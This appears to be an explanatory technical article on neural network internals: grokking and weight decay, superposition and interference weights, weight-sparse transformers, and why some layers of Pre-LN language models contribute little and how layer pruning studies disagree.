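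Similar competition may occur outside arithmetic. Singh and colleagues studied transformers that could either infer an answer from examples in the prompt or recall it from their weights. Without weight decay, recall later replaced inference, but with weight decay inference remained strong. Varma and colleagues suggest that efficiency explains this too. They don't expect equally sharp transitions in ordinary language models, which need many circuits with a wide range of efficiencies and learning speeds.

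### Grokking without weight decay

Networks sometimes grok without weight decay, which is the main evidence against a purely decay-based explanation. Varma and colleagues cite two reports of this, by Power and colleagues (2021) and by Thilak and colleagues (2022), though grokking is slower and harder to produce without decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without regularisation in their main setup. Thilak and colleagues linked grokking to "slingshots", sudden instabilities that occur with optimisers such as Adam, but most of Varma and colleagues' runs grokked without them.

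Varma and colleagues accept that their account is incomplete and suggest that gradient descent itself may also favour efficient circuits. On a classification task, the weights can keep growing after every answer is correct. In ReLU networks without biases, this growth tends to increase the gap between correct and incorrect logits relative to the size of the weights. An efficient circuit could then dominate by growing faster, even if the memorising weights did not shrink.

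*A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) treats grokking as selection between regions of parameter space. Curve-fitting experiments by Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026) suggest that weight decay can also cause grokking by aligning one set of neurons, without one circuit replacing another.

There is good evidence that small transformers trained on modular addition with strong weight decay lose their memorising components late in training. In other settings, a delayed rise in test accuracy does not by itself show that any parameters have disappeared.

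### More features than dimensions

In modular addition, researchers can separate the general method from everything else by frequency. Circuits are usually harder to separate because they share weights. One reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons or residual stream dimensions by giving features directions that are not at right angles to one another.

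Three features can share two dimensions, for example, if their directions are 120° apart:

f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), f₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The network reads a feature by taking the dot product of its direction with the stored vector and applying a ReLU. If only f₁ is active, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and the ReLU removes both errors. If f₁ and f₂ are both active, the network reads each as 0.5 instead of 1. When each feature is active on 2% of inputs, independently of the others, a given pair is active together on only 0.04% of inputs. The network can then represent a third feature with only a small increase in error.

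Superposition makes individual weights hard to remove because one weight can affect several features at once. Suppose an engineer sets the first coordinate of f₂ to zero to stop it interfering with f₁. The dot product of f₁ and f₂ becomes zero, but the readout of f₂ when it is active alone falls to 0.75. The dot product of f₂ and f₃ also changes from −0.5 to −0.75, so those two features interfere more.

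The dot products are examples of virtual weights, which describe how strongly one feature directly affects another through the shared dimensions. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) studied virtual weights that exist only because features share dimensions, which they call interference weights. They trained small networks to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions and reproduce them. When they repeated the training from a different random start, the useful virtual weights were clearly positive both times, but the interference weights in the two runs were unrelated.

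In that network, the useful weights were also larger than most of the interference weights. In a more complicated network, with 128 features in 16 dimensions, the two kinds overlapped in size, so a large virtual weight is not necessarily useful.

### Helpful, harmful and ineffective virtual weights

In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for interference in a one-layer transformer trained on text and code. The model had 2.9 million parameters and a 256-dimensional residual stream. Because single MLP neurons often respond to several unrelated things, the researchers trained a second network to imitate the MLP with 4,096 features that are easier to interpret. They then calculated the roughly 331 million virtual weights between the model's tokens, positions, features and logits.

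One of these weights shows how interference can persist in a trained model. It is the largest virtual weight from the token "IN" (as in ACETYLCHOLINE) directly to the logits, and it promotes "utions". In the training data, "utions" never follows "IN", so the weight can only make predictions worse. It does little damage because other parts of the model keep the probability of "utions" very low.

Turner and colleagues measured two properties of each virtual weight. Its effectiveness is roughly how much the model's output probabilities change when the weight is removed, measured as a KL divergence. For a virtual weight w that feeds one logit directly, it is

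½ w² · average of s²p(1 − p),

where s is the activity of the weight's source and p is the probability of its target token. This has the same form as the saliency in Optimal Brain Damage. If w is 2 and its source is active at strength 1 on 1% of tokens, its effectiveness is 0.0018 when p is 0.1 on those tokens, but only 0.00000002 when p is one in a million.

A weight's helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when it is removed, so a harmful weight has negative helpfulness. In a random sample of 7,765 virtual weights, 47.6% had positive helpfulness, about 13% had zero, and about 40% had negative helpfulness. Many of the measured effects were too small to distinguish from zero. The combined effect of the helpful weights was about 13 times that of the harmful ones. The most effective weights were overwhelmingly helpful, and harmful ones were more common among moderately effective weights.

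Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the loss by about 0.01 nats, which increased perplexity by about 1%. Removing 85% raised the loss by 0.07 nats. Choosing which weights to remove by size did much more damage at the same sparsity. Performance was much worse when only 1% of the virtual weights remained, which is roughly the number of parameters the model stores.

### Why these weights cannot simply be deleted

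Pruning 70% of the virtual weights does not mean that 70% of the model's parameters are redundant. The remaining 30% still come to about 99 million virtual weights, 34 times the number of stored parameters. Each virtual weight is a calculated product of stored weights. For the direct path from token i to the logit of token j, it is

Vᵢⱼ = Σᵣ EᵢᵣUᵣⱼ,

where E holds the input embeddings, U holds the output weights, and r runs over the 256 dimensions of the residual stream. The two matrices contain about 2.1 million stored numbers but determine 16.8 million virtual weights. Changing a single number in the embedding of "IN" can change its virtual weights to all 4,096 tokens.

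The same formula explains why training can leave harmful virtual weights in place. Considering this path alone, the gradient for a stored weight is

∂L/∂Eᵢᵣ = Σⱼ (∂L/∂Vᵢⱼ) Uᵣⱼ.

Training can bring this sum to zero while its individual terms remain nonzero. The loss would fall if "utions" alone became less likely after "IN", but that would require changing stored weights that also affect useful predictions. A harmful virtual weight can therefore survive even at a minimum of the loss.

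This model's loss was still falling when training stopped, which may be a simpler explanation for some of its harmful weights. Longer training might have weakened them. The model was also trained without weight decay, so the results don't show how decay would change the share of ineffective weights.

The counts also depend on which features are chosen. A different set could describe the same computation with fewer connections, and Turner and colleagues think finding such a set is more promising than improving their pruning score. But interference also appears on the direct path from tokens to logits, which starts and ends at vocabulary entries that need no interpretation.

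### Training transformers with very few weights

If circuits share weights because sharing carries little penalty, limiting the number of weights should make the circuits more separate. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tested this at OpenAI with language models trained on Python code. After each AdamW update, they kept the largest entries in every weight matrix and set the rest to zero. They began training with all the weights in use and gradually reduced the number that could be nonzero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

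This is a form of pruning, but a weight set to zero could return if one update made it larger than the smallest weight kept in its matrix. This was possible because Gao and colleagues still computed gradients and Adam's running averages for every weight.

They then looked for the smallest circuit that could perform each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, an algorithm replaced the activity of as many neurons and other components as possible with their average values. At the same task loss, circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model that predicted code equally well.

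The circuit for closing strings needed nine connections. One neuron detected an opening quotation mark and another distinguished single from double quotes. An attention head then found the opening mark and copied its type to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit had 41 connections to the rest of the model, so at least 32 were not needed for the task. Extreme sparsity reduced sharing but did not give every function its own components.

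Replacing only the circuit's activity with its average severely damaged performance, so the rest of the model was not a complete backup for these tasks.

Researchers could also predict a mistake from the circuit for nested lists. The circuit detects opening brackets and averages this signal over all the preceding text, so the signal weakens in a long list. As expected, the full model often closed long nested lists with one bracket instead of two. However, Turner and colleagues cite a replication by Drori, who found that circuits in weight-sparse models can misrepresent what the model computes.

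With the total number of parameters fixed, models with fewer nonzero weights had smaller circuits but were less capable, with higher loss on ordinary code. Making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed made circuits smaller and lowered the loss. A wider model has more possible positions for each nonzero weight, and the choice of positions can store information. If one weight in 1,000 is nonzero, the positions can store up to about 11 bits per nonzero weight, in addition to what the weights' values store.

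Gao and colleagues describe their sparse models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping the models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The sparse models have higher loss than dense models of the same total size, which suggests that many of the extra weights in a dense model help lower its loss, even though they make its circuits harder to separate.

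### When spare capacity finds other work

Whether a network has spare capacity depends on how much it still has to learn from the training data. One way to compare networks is to count the bits each would have to memorise per parameter. In modular addition with 113 possible answers, storing one arbitrary answer takes log₂ 113, or about 6.8, bits. Storing all the answers in Nanda and colleagues' training set would take about 26,000 bits. Their network had about 227,000 parameters, so it needed to memorise at most 0.12 bits per parameter.

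That network had room to build the general circuit while the memorising one still worked. Even at one bit per parameter, it could have stored about 33,000 answers, more than the entire addition table. The memorising components therefore did not disappear for lack of space. Weight decay penalised them, and since the network already fitted all its training data, the freed weights were not needed for another task.

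By contrast, the one-layer language model in Turner and colleagues' study had too few parameters to memorise its whole training text. It trained on about 98 million tokens, and its final loss was 3.33 nats (4.8 bits) per token. Memorising everything it could not predict would have taken about 160 bits per parameter, but a parameter stored as a 32-bit number can hold at most 32. The model could therefore have used any freed capacity to reduce its loss, either by memorising more of the text or by learning rules that predict it.

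These are limits calculated from the training data, not measurements of how much the networks memorised. A network's real capacity depends on its architecture and on which weight settings training can reach. It is lower than the number of bits in the stored weights because many settings compute the same function.

When a network lacks the capacity to memorise all its data, learning a general rule lowers the training loss because the rule predicts examples that the network has no room to store. A network with enough capacity can reach a low training loss through either memorisation or the rule, so something else, such as weight decay, has to favour the rule.

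A network can use spare capacity only if gradients reach it. Olah and colleagues point out that if a network gave every pair of features its own weight, further training might use the added capacity for more features in superposition. This could happen because the new weights would receive gradients. Silent and nearly idle neurons get little or no gradient, so a model can run short of capacity while some of its neurons do almost nothing.

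## Why some layers of large language models contribute little

A language model can contain whole layers that change its output only slightly, even though they receive gradients throughout training. This is partly because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, and as this running total grows, each new addition makes up a smaller share of it.

### How the residual stream outgrows its layers

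Most current language models normalise the stream before each layer reads it, an arrangement called Pre-LN. Layer l computes

xₗ₊₁ = xₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ)),

where xₗ is the stream, LN is the normalisation and Fₗ is the layer's attention or MLP computation. Normalisation gives Fₗ an input of standard size however large xₗ is, so the layer's output, or update, doesn't automatically grow with the stream.

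Suppose that each update has length 1 and that the updates are independent with mean zero. The cross terms then average to zero, and the squared lengths add up:

E‖x‖² after l layers = 1 + 1 + … + 1 = l.

After l layers, the residual stream has a typical length of √l, and the next update is 1/√l times as long as the stream. That ratio is 50% after four layers, 18% after 32 and 10% after 100. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) gives this calculation. A length of √l means that variance grows linearly with depth, and *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth for a full Pre-LN transformer.

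The layer also becomes less sensitive to its input. Normalisation divides the stream by its length, so a small change in the stream reaches Fₗ reduced by a factor of √l. The Jacobian, the table of derivatives of the layer's output stream with respect to its input stream, is therefore roughly

I + A/√l,

where I is the identity and A is the derivative of the layer's own computation at standard size. As l grows, the layer approaches an identity mapping, which passes the stream on unchanged.

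In this calculation, every layer's update has length 1, so late updates are as large as early ones in the final sum. Early layers have more influence because their updates are part of the input to every later layer.

Training can make later updates longer. *Learning in Compact Spaces* argues that layer *l* needs an update of length about √*l* to overwrite what the stream already contains. Weight decay limits the large weight matrices, so the paper attributes the extra length mainly to γ, the trainable scale in each normalisation step. But longer updates also make the stream grow faster. If every update is 30% as long as the stream, the squared length rises by 9% per layer, or about sixteenfold over 32 layers. *Bounded Hyperbolic Tangent* (2026) points out that limiting the size of each update doesn't prevent this growth, because bounded updates still accumulate.

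### Layer removal and the "curse of depth"

Two studies in 2024 made layer redundancy widely known. In *ShortGPT*, Men and colleagues scored each layer by its Block Influence, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the layer's input and output, and removed the layers with the lowest scores. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov and colleagues reported that they could remove up to half the layers with little loss of performance.

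Block Influence is low partly because the sum in the residual stream grows. If an update of length 1 is at right angles to a stream of length √l, the score is 1 − √(l/(l + 1)). The score falls from 0.106 at l = 4 to 0.015 at l = 32, regardless of how much the update contributes to the model's predictions.

Later tests of Men and colleagues' method gave less encouraging results. Yun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression*, used it to remove seven of the 32 layers of Llama-3.1-8B without retraining. Average perplexity on three text collections rose from 8.5 to 67.2. Average accuracy on nine language and commonsense tests fell from 67.8% to 57.1%, compared with about 36% for guessing. With nine layers removed, perplexity exceeded 2,000. Removing seven layers from OLMo-3-7B did less damage, raising perplexity from 14.3 to 30.0.

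In 2025, Sun and colleagues called the weak contribution of later layers the "curse of depth" and attributed it to the growth of the residual stream under Pre-LN. Their theorem assumes that the stream's variance grows exponentially with depth. Each layer is then so much closer to the identity than the one before it that even infinitely many further layers have a limited combined effect on the gradient. Updates of constant length produce only linear growth, so the theorem describes a more extreme case than the calculation above.

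The proposed remedy, LayerNorm Scaling, multiplies the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l. If a layer's output shrinks in proportion to its input, the squared length of the stream after 32 layers is 1 + ½ + … + 1/32, or about 4.1, instead of 32. But the update of layer 32 shrinks too, and its length falls from 18% to 9% of the stream's. The remedy therefore doesn't make late updates relatively larger at the start of training, so any improvement in the use of late layers has to come from how the weights develop afterwards.

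### Counting useful layers

In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) measured how many layers do more than a linear calculation. They fitted a linear map to predict a layer's outputs from its inputs, then replaced the layer with that map. A layer counts as useful if this raises the model's loss by more than 10%, and the usefulness score is the share of useful layers. At a loss of 2.7 nats, a 10% increase raises perplexity by about 31%.

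They trained Pre-LN models of the same width with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, and counted 12, 13, 15 and 18 useful layers respectively. Doubling the depth from 16 to 32 layers thus added only five useful layers, while perplexity improved from 13.65 to 13.47. (For the 12-layer model, their text gives a score of 0.75, which would mean nine useful layers instead of 12.)

The threshold matters more than Muhtar and colleagues suggest. They say that few layers fall near it, but raising it from 5% to 20% lowered a 32-layer model's score from 0.72 to 0.44, a difference of about nine layers. The shallower model scored higher at every threshold, so the comparison between depths is more reliable than the exact counts.

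They also trained 1.2-billion-parameter models that differed only in the strength of weight decay, λ. The table also includes a causal score, which measures how much skipping a layer changes the updates of later layers, and a permutation score, which measures how much swapping two layers changes the loss.

| Weight decay λ | Perplexity | Causal score | Permutation score | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
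| 0 | 15.63 | 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 15.20 | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 14.83 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 1.0 | 15.55 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 3.0 | 773.42 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.63 |

Stronger weight decay, up to 0.1, improved perplexity and all three scores. It also brought more weights close to zero and reduced the variance of the last layer's output. Muhtar and colleagues interpret this as sparsity limiting the growth of the residual stream. Their supporting theorem covers a simplified residual network without normalisation, which they describe as a proxy for a transformer, not a faithful model of one.

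The gain in usefulness is small. If the model has 16 layers, which would fit the scores, the rise from 0.75 to 0.81 is one additional useful layer. Muhtar and colleagues report both values in different places for what appears to be the same 16-layer configuration, so a difference of one layer may be within the variation between runs. Perplexity and the other two scores also improved, which makes the result more convincing but doesn't show that better use of depth lowered perplexity.

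Low variance isn't enough to make layers useful. Variance was lowest with the strongest decay, which ruined the model. That model still had a usefulness score of 0.63, so the score alone isn't a measure of quality. In a separate test, smaller initial weights reduced the variance of the last layer from about 3,000 to 2,000 but left the usefulness score at 0.81.

Other changes also raised usefulness. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through only a few of many parallel MLPs. One such model scored 0.94, while an ordinary model that used the same number of parameters per token scored 0.81. However, the mixture-of-experts model had about seven times as many parameters in total. Combining several kinds of sparsity raised the score of a 32-layer, 1.2-billion-parameter model from 0.53 to 0.75. Its average accuracy on two tests was more than four points above that of a 16-layer model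 of the same size.

### Similar states before and after training

Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, compared trained models with untrained ones of the same architecture. They measured how similar the stream is after different layers, on a scale from 0 to 1, over 10,000 passages of text. Their effective depth is equal to

1 / (average similarity over all pairs of layers, counting each layer with itself).

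If all the states were unrelated, the effective depth would equal the number of layers. If they were identical, it would be 1.

A running sum keeps the effective depth low even when every update is completely different from the others. In that case, the similarity by this measure between the sums after l and m layers is l/m, for l below m. Layers 16 and 32 have a similarity of 0.5, and layers 31 and 32 have 0.97. Averaging over all pairs gives an effective depth of 2L/(L + 1) for L layers, which is always below 2 and is 1.94 for 32 layers.

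In 15 of 16 trained models, the effective depth was a further 20–44% lower, largely because the updates were correlated. Gahtan and colleagues also compared nine trained models with randomly initialised versions. Effective depth divided by the number of layers differed by at most 0.018 between the two versions, and they concluded that the redundancy comes from the architecture rather than a fault of training.

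Dividing effective depth by the number of layers makes the effect of training look smaller than it is. Training lowered the effective depth of Qwen3.5-2B, which has 24 layers, from about 1.5 to 1.1, and raised that of Llama-3.1-8B from about 1.1 to 1.5. These changes are considerable, since the effective depth of a sum of unrelated updates can't exceed 2.

The comparison also can't show which trained layers are useful, because random layers perform no useful computation, yet their stream looks similar by this measure. Gahtan and colleagues warn against treating a low effective depth as evidence of unused layers, and they found it a poor guide to which layers to prune. The comparison does establish that similarity between neighbouring states comes largely from the residual connection. In a small 12-layer model, Gahtan and colleagues weakened the part of the stream that each layer passes on.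 Mild weakening left the effective depth per layer unchanged, and any reduction large enough to raise it substantially also disrupted training.

### How the choice of test changes the layers

Whether a layer looks redundant also depends on what the pruned model has to do. Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, removed seven or nine layers from Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. They chose the layers either to minimise perplexity on C4, a collection of web text, or to preserve the model's preference for correct answers to commonsense questions. They tried each criterion with seven search methods, from scoring layers once to evolutionary search.

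The perplexity criterion mostly selected neighbouring layers from the middle and later parts of the models, while the commonsense criterion selected layers that were more spread out. With the simplest search, removing seven layers from Llama-3.1-8B raised average perplexity from 10.3 to 21.0 under the perplexity criterion and to 166 under the commonsense criterion. The model with a perplexity of 166 still answered 62.5% of commonsense questions correctly, compared with 75.9% for the intact model and about 37.5% for guessing, so a model can become very bad at predicting text while keeping much of its ability to choose between given answers.

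The choice of criterion affected perplexity far more than the choice of search method did, but the two choices affected task accuracy about equally. Kim and colleagues changed the objective and the data together, so their experiment doesn't show how much each mattered.

Yun and colleagues' pruning method, which compares the stream at different layers, chose exactly the same layers with C4 as with WikiText-2, a set of encyclopedia articles. The choice also stayed the same with 32 to 512 samples. This doesn't contradict the other result, because both collections contain general text and the method never measures loss on a task. It shows that a ranking can be stable across similar data without being right for every use of the model.

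The pattern of similarity between layers also varied between model families. Average similarity was about 0.45 in Llama-3.1-8B, where the most similar layers were mostly neighbours, and about 0.64 in Qwen3-14B, where similarity extended across more of the network's depth. A rule that always removes one block of consecutive layers will therefore suit some families better than others.

### When removing later layers hurts more

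Chen and Wei (2026), in *Post-LayerNorm Is Back*, found a pattern that seems to contradict the curse of depth. They removed one layer at a time and measured the rise in perplexity. The first few layers were critical, and removing one could push perplexity above 10,000. Among the remaining layers, removing a deeper one tended to do more damage. They saw this in a Pre-LN model they trained, in a version with different normalisation, and in Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which have 80 layers each.

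| Study | Models | Measurement | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhtar and colleagues | New models with 12–32 layers | Loss after a linear map replaces a layer | The useful share falls as models get deeper |
| Gahtan and colleagues | Nine trained and untrained pairs | Similarity of the stream between layers | Similarity is high even before training |
| Kim and colleagues | Three 8-billion-parameter models | Perplexity or commonsense answers after removing 7 or 9 layers | The two criteria select different layers |
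| Chen and Wei | Two new models and two with 70–72 billion parameters | Perplexity after removing one layer | After the first few, later layers matter more |

Some of these conflicts disappear once we distinguish how similar the residual stream is from layer to layer from what the layers contribute. Gahtan and colleagues show that architecture makes the stream similar across layers, and Muhtar and colleagues show that training settings can change what the layers contribute even when the architecture is fixed.

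Removing a layer can also harm the model even when the layer is close to the identity. Suppose a layer adds the same vector c to every stream. Its Jacobian is the identity, because changing the input changes the output by the same amount. But deleting the layer removes c, which may be essential for the final prediction. A layer that performs an important linear calculation also fails the usefulness test, since a linear map can replace it, but the model may fail if the layer is deleted without a replacement.

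A layer's position also matters. Many later layers can compensate for a missing early layer, as in the self-repair experiments, but the last layers have few or none after them. Removing a late layer could therefore do more damage even if its update is relatively small, though Chen and Wei did not test this explanation.

Studies that rank layers by perplexity disagree about which ones are expendable. Kim and colleagues found mainly middle and later layers, whereas Chen and Wei found that shallower layers were more redundant after the critical first few. Both used C4, but their models differed in size and training. Removing a group of layers can also have a different effect from removing each one alone. Testing single and group removals on the same models would show whether these differences explain the conflict. The comparison between perplexity and commonsense tasks already rules out the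 claim that every language model has one fixed set of redundant layers.

### What changing the normalisation did

Early transformers normalised the stream after each addition, an arrangement called Post-LN:

xₗ₊₁ = LN(xₗ + Fₗ(xₗ)).

Post-LN normalises the stream after each update, which keeps it at a standard size, so it can't outgrow the updates. But if the stream and the update are equally large, normalisation divides the gradient along the residual connection by √2 at every layer. After 64 layers, the gradient along this path has shrunk by a factor of 2³², or about four billion. Pre-LN avoids this problem, which is why it became the usual choice.

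Chen and Wei's design, KEEL, computes

xₗ₊₁ = LN(αxₗ + Fₗ(LN(xₗ))),

where α is the total number of layers. They count attention and MLP computations as separate layers, so their 512-layer model has 256 ordinary transformer layers. With α = 512, the gradient along the residual connection keeps about 99.9% of its size through the whole network. If the stream and the output of Fₗ start equally large, however, each update is only 1/512 as long as the part of the stream carried forward. KEEL therefore makes deep training more stable without starting it with large updates.

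Removing shallow layers after training damaged KEEL more than it damaged the Pre-LN model. Chen and Wei conclude that KEEL's design made the shallow layers less redundant and increased the model's effective depth. They use that term for the number of layers that matter, not for the similarity measure of Gahtan and colleagues. The improvement therefore extended beyond the late layers affected by the curse of depth.

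KEEL also scored higher on GSM8K, a test of multi-step school mathematics problems. With 512 layers, 3 billion parameters and 250 billion training tokens, KEEL scored 43.8% and Pre-LN scored 38.1% at the same learning rate. At a quarter of that rate, the scores were almost equal, at 30.5% and 30.3%. Much of KEEL's advantage therefore depended on the higher learning rate. After a trillion tokens, KEEL scored 60.9% and Pre-LN scored 51.0%, but KEEL's learning rate in that comparison was one and a half times as high because the Pre-LN model had become unstable.

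*LayerRoPE* (2026) disputes that growth of the residual stream is a fault. In 16 pretrained models from nine families, γ grew and changed direction with depth, which could provide each layer with its position in the network. The proposed design lets the stream grow and adjusts each layer according to its depth. The paper reports that this design matched the loss of a 1.3-billion-parameter Pre-LN model with 3.4 times less compute, and improved almost steadily up to 512 layers. If these results hold, a model can have a large residual stream and still make good use of its depth.

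Architecture makes weak layers likely, but the training schedule can also affect how much each layer contributes. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) studied models that gain layers during training. Their later layers contributed more than those of models that had all their layers from the start, even when both kinds used LayerNorm Scaling.

### Why a dispensable layer may matter for reasoning

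Perplexity is computed from the average loss over all tokens, including many that are easy to predict. If a layer matters on only 1% of tokens and removing it raises the loss on those by 1 nat, average loss rises by 0.01 nats and perplexity by about 1%. The damage can be much greater in a long solution where every step has to be right. If removing the layer lowers accuracy per step from 99% to 95%, the chance of getting 20 independent steps all right falls from 82% to 36%.

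Actual pruned models can also predict text better, as measured by lower perplexity, but do worse on tasks. Yun and colleagues compared their method with Shortened LLaMA, an earlier method that chooses which layers to remove by measuring the effects of removing them. After losing seven layers, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 18.6 and an accuracy of 49.4% on the nine tests with Shortened LLaMA, compared with 42.0 and 57.2% with their method. Likewise, when Kim and colleagues pruned by perplexity, lower perplexity had a weak or negative association with commonsense accuracy across the seven search methods.

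In these tests, a model mostly chooses between short answers. Yun and colleagues left multi-step mathematics to future work. The evidence that depth helps with such mathematics comes from training models of different shapes. Chen and Wei compared two 3-billion-parameter Pre-LN models, one with 512 layers and the other with 128 layers and twice the width. The wide model had the lower training loss and nearly the same average score, but the deep model scored higher on the mathematics test GSM8K (38.1% to 35.3%). The deep model did slightly better on one programming test (17.7% to 16.5%), and the wide model did slightly better on another (24.4% to 22.8%).

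An engineer who wants to remove layers from a model used for mathematics should therefore test whether the model can still write complete solutions to mathematics problems without those layers. A small rise in perplexity on web text is weak evidence that it can.
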